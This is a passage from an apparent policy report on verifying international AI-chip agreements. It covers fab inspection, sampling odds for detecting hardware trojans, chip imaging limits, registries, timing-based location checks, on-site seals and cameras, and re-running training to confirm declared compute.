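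Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors check the design by examining a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, for the required mechanisms. Their closest precedent is inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its inspectors tour a plant, draw up a detailed plan, carry out physical checks and review the records, and they inspect more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous. These inspections are good evidence that international inspectors can work inside commercial factories. But a chip inspector may have to find a few altered circuits among billions of transistors, whereas a chemical inspector usually knows which substances to test for.

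### A procedure for the production line

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed procedure for finding such alterations in FlexHEG devices, mainly in their guarantee processors. An international body could run the oversight, or the main member states could each do so independently, or both.

The procedure begins with the production equipment, some of which could have locks that restrict it to the approved design. The plant would need permission from a representative of the international body before making anything else on the locked machines. Aarne and Petrie do not specify how the locks would work. The locks could be a serious nuisance in a large TSMC plant, which switches between many customers' designs. They would be more practical in a plant, or on a separate line, that made only guarantee processors.

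While the production line runs, observers are on site, for instance one from each major bloc of member states, and security cameras monitor the facility. The plant controls who can enter and checks staff backgrounds for connections to intelligence agencies, among other things.

Every guarantee processor then goes through automated tests. Manufacturers already test ordinary chips for faults, but Aarne and Petrie want a different party to test these processors, ideally the international body, several member states or both. A random draw decides which testing site receives the chips from each production line, so an attacker who controlled one line and one testing site could not count on that site receiving the altered chips. The chips travel between sites in tamper-evident packaging.

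Automated tests are quick enough to run on every chip, but they mostly check that a chip gives the right answers to ordinary inputs. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out that these tests offer limited protection against changes that leave a chip's normal behaviour intact. A chip with a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal could pass every test.

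Aarne and Petrie therefore add a much harder examination for a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. Testers feed the devices large numbers of unusual inputs (fuzzing) and tamper with the devices to see whether they disable themselves as designed. They also image the chips in great detail and compare the images with the approved design. Much of this work destroys the device. Thorough imaging is expensive, so it might be done on only some of the sampled chips.

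The remaining devices go to customers in random assortments, which makes it hard for an attacker to collect an altered batch. If 1,000 chips were altered, a buyer who took 1% of the output would receive 10 of them on average, and would have to buy the entire output to be sure of getting them all.

Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole procedure and pay people to find weaknesses in it. Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack, and authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, would regularly try to subvert production. Keeping the procedure secret would add little protection, because the most likely attackers are the participating states, which would know how the oversight worked.

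An attacker would have to alter several machines without the observers noticing, interfere with the random draw so that the altered chips reached a testing site it controlled, and then hope that the final sample missed them. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. That is convincing if the attacker is a criminal group or a few dishonest employees, but less so if it is the government of the country where the plant stands. Such a government could pressure the engineers, the guards and the local testing site at the same time, and the layers of protection would then no longer be independent.

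The random draw is the hardest part for a host government to control, provided that other countries take part. In one standard method, each country chooses a secret number after the plant has finished and sealed the chips. Each country then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its number, so that it cannot change the number later. Once all the fingerprints are published, the countries reveal their numbers, and the combined result determines which chips go to the laboratory. As long as one country chose its number at random and kept it secret until then, nobody could have known in advance which chips to leave untampered.

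### How many altered chips a sample would catch

Suppose the output contains n altered chips, and each chip has a probability p of being sampled. The chance of missing any given altered chip is 1 − p, and the chance of missing all n is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie mistakenly describe this last expression as the chance that no altered chip is sampled, though they use it correctly in their worked example.

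If inspectors sampled 1 in every 1,000 chips, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only about a 10% chance of picking at least one of 100. For a 95% chance, they would need to sample about 3 in every 1,000 chips if 1,000 were altered, or about 3 in every 100 if 100 were altered. The total output doesn't affect these probabilities, but it does affect how many chips the laboratory has to examine.

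The figures so far assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it receives. If it misses half of them at random, the effective sampling rate halves. The chance of detection then falls from 63% to 39% for 1,000 altered chips, and from 10% to 5% for 100. To restore a 95% chance of detection for 1,000 altered chips, inspectors would have to sample about 6 in 1,000 chips, twice as many as before.

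Random misses, such as those caused by dust covering part of an image, are easier to deal with. But the altered chips in a batch probably all have the same alteration, so a laboratory whose method cannot detect it in one chip will not detect it in the others. The last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the method can detect the alteration. The whole table assumes a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000.

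| Altered chips | Perfect test | Test misses half at random | Even chance that the method can never see the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

If a test misses altered chips at random, examining more chips makes up for its poor accuracy. But if the method cannot reveal the alteration, the chance of detection never rises above 50%, even if the laboratory examines every chip.

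The plan to image only some of the sampled chips also lowers the chance of catching alterations that only imaging can reveal. If the laboratory images one sampled chip in ten, the sampling rate for these alterations falls to 1 in 10,000, and the chance of catching one of 1,000 altered chips drops from 63% to about 10%. The 63% that Aarne and Petrie give thus applies only to alterations that the cheaper tests can find.

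Whether these odds are good enough depends on what the attacker wants. Ansari's main worry is a flaw that every chip in a production run shares. Any sample would contain it, so detection depends on whether the laboratory can recognise the flaw, and the sampling rate hardly matters. But Aarne and Petrie say that a single compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful AI model from a protected data centre. A sample of 1 in 1,000 would miss that device 99.9% of the time.

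Sampling is most useful against an attacker who needs hundreds or thousands of altered chips for a large cluster. It also makes repeated cheating risky. With a perfect test, someone who slipped 100 altered chips into production every month would have a 90% chance of going undetected for the first month, but only a 30% chance of going undetected for a year. A treaty with very low limits on unmonitored clusters would need more sampling. MIRI's draft caps them at 16 H100-equivalents, and 100 altered H100s would be about six times that if their owner could bring them together.

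### What imaging can find

Scanning electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometres, but they show only the surface. To see a whole chip, technicians have to image each layer and then remove it to reach the next, which destroys the chip. Software then compares the images with the design.

The best-known public test of this method dates from 2023. Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium examined chips from four generations of manufacturing technology, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not alter the finished chips, so they made small changes to the design files and tested whether software comparing the two would find the mismatches. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. All three it missed were in the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of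 standard cells, the small blocks that carry out logical operations.

The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. Puschner called this a very good rate, which it is for chips of that size. At the same rate, a design with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms that somebody would have to check.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. Their better matching method missed none of the changes, but they found that in every generation some cells with different functions look identical. Better software can therefore correct many mistakes, but it can't remove the limit in the last column of the table.

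Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which is several generations ahead of anything in that test. Imaging can now capture the necessary detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes how researchers in Switzerland used X-rays in 2024 to image part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres. The previous record, from 2017, was 15 nanometres. X-rays can pass through a chip without destroying it, but for the new record the team first had to cut out a piece less than 5 micrometres across. The institute has also imaged a flat chip of the 16-nanometre generation without isolating a small piece, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres.

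These results are a long way from routine inspection. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, some of whom belong to the record-setting team, write in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow for inspecting microchips on a large scale. They hope to speed them up by exploiting the regular structure of chips. The record also depended on a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that few countries have. Commercial X-ray machines typically resolve details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That may be enough to find a problem in a chip's packaging, but it is far too coarse to show a changed transistor.

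Electron microscopes are slow at imaging whole chips. At one nanometre per pixel, a square millimetre contains a trillion pixels. A microscope that spends two microseconds on each pixel needs about 23 days to image that area of a single layer. An H100 die covers about 814 square millimetres, so one microscope would need roughly 50 years for one layer. A laboratory could use many microscopes to save time. It could also image only the most sensitive parts of the chip, but an attacker who knew which parts it skipped could hide an alteration there.

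A guarantee processor would be much easier to inspect than an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart note that it could be far less powerful, so a plant could make it with older technology. If 5 nanometres per pixel were enough for a 28-nanometre chip, the same microscope would scan a square millimetre in about 22 hours and a small processor in a few days. This is a strong practical reason to put the security functions in a separate, simple chip. Inspecting the guarantee processor would not reveal alterations to the AI chip, so the processor would have to work even if the AI chip were untrustworthy.

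Governments may be better at reconstructing the circuits of finished chips than public research suggests. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 187 papers on the subject and found a widening gap between academic work and modern manufacturing. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and most practical use is in national security and the protection of supply chains. Only 30 sets of data or tools from these papers had been published, and the team could reproduce the main results for just seven. A treaty would need more reproducible work, because an accusation based on one laboratory's images would persuade other states only if their own laboratories could repeat the analysis.

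### What chip factories check today

No AI chip plant has inspectors from rival states. The closest measure in current law is a US rule that requires chip factories to check their customers. It followed a case in which dies made by TSMC reached Huawei. The diversion came to light in October 2024, after the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die inside. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the case as an example of how Chinese firms use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around export controls.

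The case shows a limit of factory inspection. TSMC could have made every die exactly to the customer's design and recorded every one, and the information about the customer would still have been false. To notice the problem, inspectors would have had to compare the design with those of restricted companies or track the dies until someone installed them in servers. Tracking the dies depends on a registry that continues after the sale.

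The US issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule in January 2025. It applies to factories that export logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology, including chips unrelated to AI. The factory must obtain a declaration of each chip's performance from an approved or authorised designer or an approved packaging company. If the factory packages the chip itself, it can make the declaration instead. If there is no reliable declaration, the US can block the chip's export even if its performance is below the controlled level.

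The rule also brought more chips under control. According to CSIS, the earlier limit was 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory. The new limit is around 30 to 40 billion, depending on whether the chip has such memory and on the year of export. An H100, with 80 billion transistors, is well above both limits. Packaging companies matter because they can combine several dies, each below the limit, into one powerful chip.

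Factories had to complete an additional vetting form for their design customers and report to BIS, the US export-control office. Authorised designers must be in Taiwan or a close US ally and cannot have their headquarters in China. A Chinese designer can still have chips made if an approved packaging company outside China confirms that they fall below the limits. CSIS mentions reports that TSMC went further and stopped shipping orders that customers wanted packaged in China, even by approved companies.

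The foundry rule still appears to be in force. The Commerce Department said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework behind Burga's proposal, but the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act still relied on the foundry rule when it exempted companies that only fabricate chips. If Commerce has kept to the original timetable, the factories' periodic reports ended on 13 April 2026, and designers who want to make their own declarations must now apply for approved status.

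The foundry rule is a useful but small step towards review at manufacture. It gives BIS information about designers and packaging companies that it previously lacked, and it would make a repeat of the Huawei case harder. But the factories collect the information themselves, and CSIS doubts that BIS has the capacity to enforce the rule. One of the two CSIS authors used to be a lawyer for TSMC, which may explain the attention to the factories' burdens, but the doubt about enforcement is reasonable regardless. The rule does not require a foreign observer, a count of scrap or a laboratory examination of any chips.

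### Secrecy, delay and cost

Chipmakers would object most strongly to losing trade secrets. A resident observer could learn how TSMC arranges its production and how well each process works, information competitors would pay a great deal for. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could have limited access that still lets them confirm compliance.

Inspecting chips where they are made would work better for counting them than for checking their designs. To count chips, inspectors could stay near the points where wafers enter and dies leave, without knowing any machine's settings. To check a design, they need the chip's layout to compare with images of the chip. Nvidia keeps its layouts secret, and even if the designers of a guarantee processor published theirs, TSMC would still have to disclose the physical form of the processor's standard cells. A sensible first agreement might therefore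 cover counting for all AI chips and full design checks only for guarantee processors.

Delay is a serious objection to inspecting wafers during production. In Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes*, Michael Yu of PDF Solutions, which supplies software to chipmakers, says that leading factories cannot hold a wafer for more than two hours between steps. A complete scan of one wafer with a single electron beam can take many hours or days. Inspectors examining chips midway through production would have to remove a wafer and sacrifice it.

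Sampling finished chips does not interrupt the production line, but the rest of the batch must either wait for the results or ship before they arrive. A two-week wait would use up 1.0% to 1.4% of the time the FlexHEG researchers estimate chips stay useful at the frontier, which is a real but not prohibitive loss. If the batch shipped immediately, inspectors would need a way to find the chips again in case the laboratory discovered a problem.

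The cost of the destroyed chips is modest. At Burga's price of $25,000 for an H100, destroying 1 chip in 1,000 adds about $25 to the cost of each chip, and destroying 3 in 1,000 adds about $75. A 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 altered chips requires destroying 3 in 100, which adds more than $750, or about 3% of the price. The FlexHEG researchers guessed that buyers would tolerate a 5% increase to satisfy a regulation, so even this rate might be acceptable under a treaty.

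Fully examining a chip in a laboratory would probably cost more than the chip itself. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* explains that the most conclusive methods need special facilities, expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time for each device, so laboratories usually reserve them for small samples and suspicious batches. If a full examination cost $100,000, for example, examining 1 in 1,000 of a million chips would cost $100 million, or $100 for every chip produced. Governments could pay that, but they would have more trouble finding enough analysts whom both the United States and China trusted.

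## How would compliance be checked after chips leave the factory?

A factory count starts to go out of date as soon as chips ship. Owners resell chips, move them between buildings, rent them out and throw away the ones that fail. To keep the count accurate, a regulator needs a running record of every chip, a way to check that record remotely, and the right to send inspectors. If the rules limit training, the regulator also needs evidence of what the chips have been computing.

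### Keeping the account

A registry would keep a running record of chips. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Brass and Aarne (2024) suggest that each entry could include a unique identifier such as a serial number, the company that bought the chip, and the country or site where it runs. An entry would also need the chip's public key.

The manufacturer would open the registry entry, and the data-centre operator would report installation, moves, repairs and failures. Both the seller and the buyer should have to report each sale. If a dealer claims to have sold 800 chips to a firm that has registered only 500, officials can spot the gap without an on-site inspection. The IAEA compares reports from shippers and receivers of nuclear material in the same way.

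Aarne and Petrie would also register factories, data centres and AI chips that have no guarantee processor. Chips already in use are harder to register because no inspector counted them when they were made. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners declare these chips, inspectors visit to count them, and security cameras then monitor for removals.

The arithmetic also resembles nuclear accounting. An inspector takes the last verified stock, adds the arrivals, subtracts the chips the operator shipped out or destroyed, and compares the result with the number in the building. Suppose a data centre had 100,000 chips in January, then received 8,000, sold 2,500 and destroyed 450 during the year. It should have 105,050. If inspectors find 105,010, the operator has to explain 40 missing chips, more than twice the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored sites.

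Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they can be counted individually, so accurate records should balance exactly. A large reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, and its measurement errors over a year can exceed the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. But a chip hidden in a suitcase is harder to detect than plutonium because it doesn't emit radiation that a detector can pick up.

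An operator could hide a theft by reporting working chips as failed, since a dead chip cannot produce a digital signature to prove its identity. Under one workable procedure, the manufacturer would photograph the microscopic surface marks on each chip's package at the factory. When a chip failed, a technician would remove it on camera and lock it in a sealed container. At the next visit, an inspector would compare the marks with the photograph, try to switch the chip on, watch a machine shred the die and its memory, and close the registry entry. International inspectors already watch states destroy chemical weapons. A site with 100,000 chips might replace about 450 a year, which would fit on a few pallets while awaiting inspection.

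IAPS compares chip checks to the registers that mobile networks use to block stolen phones. The comparison overstates what a chip registry can do, because a stolen AI chip can train a model without an outside connection, while a stolen phone is of little use without a network. Closing a chip's registry entry does not stop the chip from working unless it needs an operating licence.

### Timing a chip's reply

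Location verification checks the registry remotely. A server at a known location, called a landmark, requests a signed reply from the chip and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. The chip can be no farther from the server than half that time multiplied by the signal's speed.

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 in glass fibre. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark, whatever equipment its owner uses, or within 1,000 kilometres if the signal went through fibre. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight and routers add delay.

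IAPS works through an example using real network measurements. A Japanese company registers a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal between them takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 milliseconds each way, and the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometres from Osaka. Investigators would then have a reason to ask questions but not proof of smuggling, since a chip that never left Tokyo could give the same result on a slow connection.

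The result depends on the assumed signal speed. Using the speed of light in a vacuum raises the Tokyo chip's limit from 933 to 1,400 kilometres, so the check can no longer rule out Shanghai, which is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka. IAPS expects the stricter calculation to fail compliant chips often, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem here, but adding landmarks costs money.

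IAPS estimates that several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough to detect smuggling worldwide, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its "extremely tentative" figures are $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. Fifty servers would cost between $375,000 and $1.1 million over three years, excluding the cost of investigating suspicious replies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that this was also the cheapest of the methods in the Chip Security Act, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

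Locating a chip more precisely requires more servers. An undated implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cites research that located computers to within 100 kilometres using 80 landmark servers in Europe and 450 in the United States. Under the plan, each landmark server measures the delay typically 20 times and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only add delay. Officials would compare results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

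### How an owner might cheat

An owner can easily delay a chip's reply, but the delay makes the chip look farther away. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the range of possible locations might then span the globe, which would itself be suspicious. Regulators can also set a maximum reply time and investigate every chip that exceeds it.

Speeding up a reply is more useful to a smuggler than slowing it down. Private "dark fibre" does this by avoiding the detours and congestion of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometres apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Signals in dark fibre cannot exceed 200 kilometres per millisecond, but they can make a chip appear closer than it is if the system estimates distance from the usual delays of the public internet.

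If a thief extracts a chip's secret key, any computer in the permitted country can answer location checks in the chip's place, without a fast connection to it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

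Even if the key is secure, a landmark may be measuring the response time of the wrong machine. Most AI chips cannot run the whole exchange themselves, so the server's main processor handles it. The implementation plan warns that this processor must not be able to use the AI chip's credentials remotely. Otherwise, a processor in Tokyo could answer the timed signals while the AI chip that supplied the signature was in Shanghai.

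A location check that is good enough for export controls may be too coarse for a treaty. Export officials mostly need to know which country a chip is in, while treaty inspectors need to know which building. A check accurate only to within 100 kilometres cannot distinguish a declared data centre from a secret one in the same city.

### What is in use

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in September 2025 that a demonstration of the timing method with H100 chips had succeeded. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses the same principle. It gives a rough location based on the delay in communicating with Nvidia's own servers, as an Nvidia official explained in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

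By the end of November 2026, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties.

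Fleet Intelligence runs as a small program on the customer's servers. Nvidia has published the source code and says the program only reads data. Every day the service checks signed measurements from each chip against the values Nvidia expects. This check, called attestation, works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor chips from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot attest them. The Texas smuggling case involved H100s and H200s, so some of the chips that smugglers are known to have wanted lack this protection.

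### Inside the data centre

On-site inspections are effective but expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for high-risk exports. They suggest using timing as the first check, then a video walkthrough or a visit if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and an operator could now use AI to generate a false feed.

Inspectors would arrive with the registry's list of chips for the site. They could choose racks at random, compare serial numbers, and have each chip produce a signature. Disconnecting a row of servers from the outside network first would prevent a chip elsewhere from signing in place of a missing one. If dummies had replaced 1,000 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one dummy. If there were only 16 dummies, the chance would be about 5%, so inspectors would need signatures from every chip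 under a treaty with limits as low as MIRI's.

Seals reduce the work between full counts. An inspector could put a numbered seal with a random pattern, such as glitter set in resin, across the door of each rack or the lid of each server, and photograph it. If the seal still matches the photograph on the next visit, that is evidence that nobody has opened the rack or server since. Repairs will break some seals. A site that replaces 450 chips a year would have about nine legitimate breaks a week, and each would need an entry in the repair log and a matching failed chip in the locked container. For chips in secure enclosures, inspectors would also look for drill holes, fresh adhesive and gaps in the enclosure's sensor records.

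Cameras can cover the doors, loading bays and aisles without recording any data from the computers. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so one still picture a minute is enough to catch someone removing it. That rate is too slow to capture much information from the blinking lights on network equipment. The recorder could stay on site in a sealed box and send inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture. The operator could not then alter the pictures without detection, and inspectors would open them only when a seal or a count was wrong.

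Power logs are a useful but coarse check on a site's declared size. A thousand hidden H100s would need 125 servers and draw up to 1.3 megawatts. In a 100-megawatt data centre, ordinary changes in cooling and workload could mask that extra draw. Wasil and colleagues likewise warn that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

### How much warning to give

A scheduled inspection lets the operator have the right records and staff ready, which suits an annual count. It also lets a dishonest operator stop a forbidden training run beforehand. Random inspections remove that opportunity because only the inspectorate knows the dates. In a challenge inspection, inspectors follow up a specific suspicion, raised for example when a group of chips stops responding, and can visit undeclared sites.

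The Chemical Weapons Convention shows the weakness of relying on challenge inspections. Any member can request one, but the host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and can then take up to 108 hours to let it into the site. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a request is in effect a public accusation. Random inspections involve no accusation, so inspectors are more likely to carry them out.

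Advance notice makes even random inspections less likely to detect a violation. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 30 days, and each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that inspectors choose the site. Without notice, the chance of at least one visit during the run is 1 − (29/30)^30, or 64%. Now suppose that hiding the evidence takes up to 72 hours, with every length of time equally likely. If inspectors give 24 hours' notice, the operator has a one in three chance of hiding the evidence before any given visit, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − 2/3 × 1/30)^30, or 49%.

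| Notice | Share of visits that find the evidence | Chance of detection during the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% |
| 12 hours | 83% | 57% |
| 24 hours | 67% | 49% |
| 48 hours | 33% | 28% |
| 72 hours | 0% | 0% |

In practice, the notice period starts when the operator learns of an inspection, so a visa application or hotel booking could give advance warning. Resident inspectors, or teams with standing visas, would avoid this. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

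A 64% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* applies a model from cryptography in which a cheat wants to stay hidden. Cheating is worthwhile in this model only if the gain exceeds the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of detection. To deter cheating, the loss must be about 1.6 times the gain if the chance of detection is 64%, and 3.5 times if it is 28%. A state that believes the forbidden AI model would give it a decisive advantage might accept either risk.

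Advance notice also weakens some checks more than others. To remove 1,000 chips, an operator has to unplug and carry away 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, so half a day's notice does little to undermine a chip count. Stopping a program takes seconds, so even an unannounced visit is unlikely to catch a forbidden computation unless the chips or some other device keeps a record.

### Checking what the chips computed

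Shavit's 2023 scheme would create such a record. It relies on the fact that training gradually changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The scheme has four steps:

1. The chip's firmware occasionally logs a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which includes the code, the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
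3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs, and ask the developer to match each fingerprint to a declared training run.
4. Inspectors repeat parts of the declared run to check that the transcript is genuine.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of a hidden one. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips for a secret run, and each of them logs at least one fingerprint. A random sample of 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the developer uses only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26%, but the run takes ten times as long, so inspectors have more opportunities to return.

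Re-running parts of the training prevents a developer from using a false record to make a dangerous model look harmless. Inspectors start from one saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. They only need to repeat a sample of the stretches. If the developer had falsified 5% of them, checking 100 at random would have a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^24 operations takes 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s at half their peak speed could finish in about two weeks.

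When inspectors re-run part of a model's training, their results rarely match the developer's exactly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, and these small errors grow as training continues. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-running among the problems that still need research.

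Re-running declared work is a good way to check that it was what the developer claimed. Checking that the developer did nothing else is a separate task. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre lists what its chips did and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

The margin of error has to be small. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If 10% of that time is unexplained, chips running at half speed could have performed about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in it, which is above the threshold for MIRI's proposed ban but only 1.3% of Belfield's threshold of 10^26. Ordinary inefficiency could explain a gap of that size, since chips often wait for data. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of how fast a given workload should run and how much power it should use.

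Limiting the connections between groups of chips would make some of this accounting unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. One group of 128 H100s running at half speed would need about six months to reach 10^24 operations and about 50 years to reach 10^26. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

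Ansari's ratings indicate that Shavit's full scheme is further off. Monitors outside the chip are no closer, since *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives only a rough cost estimate for a demonstration device. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne says that much of the verification technology exists in some form but nobody has standardised it. He argues that governments can't require it or write agreements about it until precise standards exist.

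### What inspectors would learn

Location checks reveal little about a company's work because they give only an approximate position, and the owner has to configure the network to allow them. The registry is more sensitive, because a full list of sites and owners would help competitors, thieves and military planners. A state could instead deposit a list with each site's entry encrypted separately, and hand over the key for a site only when inspectors selected it. That would protect most of the information and still prevent the state from changing the list after it learned where inspectors were going. However, inspectors could not search the whole list for chips that appeared twice.

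Counting chips and checking seals reveals little sensitive information. Power logs reveal more, since a competitor could use them to tell when a large training run began and ended. Inspectors could receive daily totals instead of second-by-second readings, but the totals would be less useful for checking what the chips computed.

Re-running part of the training is the hardest check to reconcile with confidentiality, because a computer has to process the developer's code, data and weights. The data may include trade secrets and customers' private documents or medical records. Fingerprints in the chips' logs keep this material private only until inspectors ask to repeat a stretch of training. Scher and Thiergart would repeat it in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". A developer could reasonably accept seals and cameras years before it accepted such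 a facility, so an agreement that limits the number of chips in each place would be easier to inspect than one that limits training.

Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need no access to code, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods closest to ready. A technician can report that someone removed servers at night without disclosing anything about a model. How well these methods work depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are, and employees in an authoritarian state may have good reason to stay silent.

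## Can rival states trust the same hardware?

An attestation or a camera feed is useful to inspectors only if they trust whoever made the equipment. If an American laboratory certified a guarantee processor, Chinese officials would have to consider that the laboratory, or the agency that wrote the standard, might have left a weakness in it for American spies. American officials would have the same worry about a Chinese certificate. A treaty between the two countries therefore needs either hardware that both can trust or checks that depend less on hardware.

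### When the standard is the problem

In 2006 the US standards institute NIST published a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The method used two constants from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. In 2007 two cryptographers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output from a short sample. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that the NSA kept such a number. The NSA has never confirmed this, and Aarne and Petrie say only that people have speculated about a deliberate weakness.

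Laboratory tests offered no protection from whoever held the secret number. Under the version of FIPS 140 then in force, laboratories checked products against the standard, so a product that followed the method exactly could get an accurate certificate.

Aarne and Petrie also mention DES, an encryption standard from the 1970s. The NSA had influenced its internal tables without explaining why, and critics suspected a backdoor, a hidden way in. In 1994 one of its IBM designers disclosed that the tables protected against a type of attack that was secret when DES was designed. The suspicion was misplaced, but it lasted nearly two decades because nobody had explained the design. A rival state would need the reasons for each design choice as well as the design itself.

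### China's questions about the H20

The same distrust now affects AI chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia sold to China, and to provide supporting documents. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the agency said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American experts had said Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. The quoted statement mentions no test of an H20.

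Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the company's chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should, because hackers could also exploit a built-in control. His example was the Clipper chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust. Reber accepted monitoring software as long as users control it and consent to it.

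Reber's argument is strong against a secret control held by one government, but weaker against a published mechanism that several states have examined. Even that mechanism could have exploitable flaws. Nvidia has also changed its position since then, and now requires some foreign cloud firms to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

Nvidia could not have proved its denial with documents either. Thorough imaging destroys a chip, and Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that nobody knows how to prove that two advanced chips are identical. A clean result for one H20 would therefore not prove that another is clean. Reber recommends "independent validation", but China would first have to accept the validator as independent.

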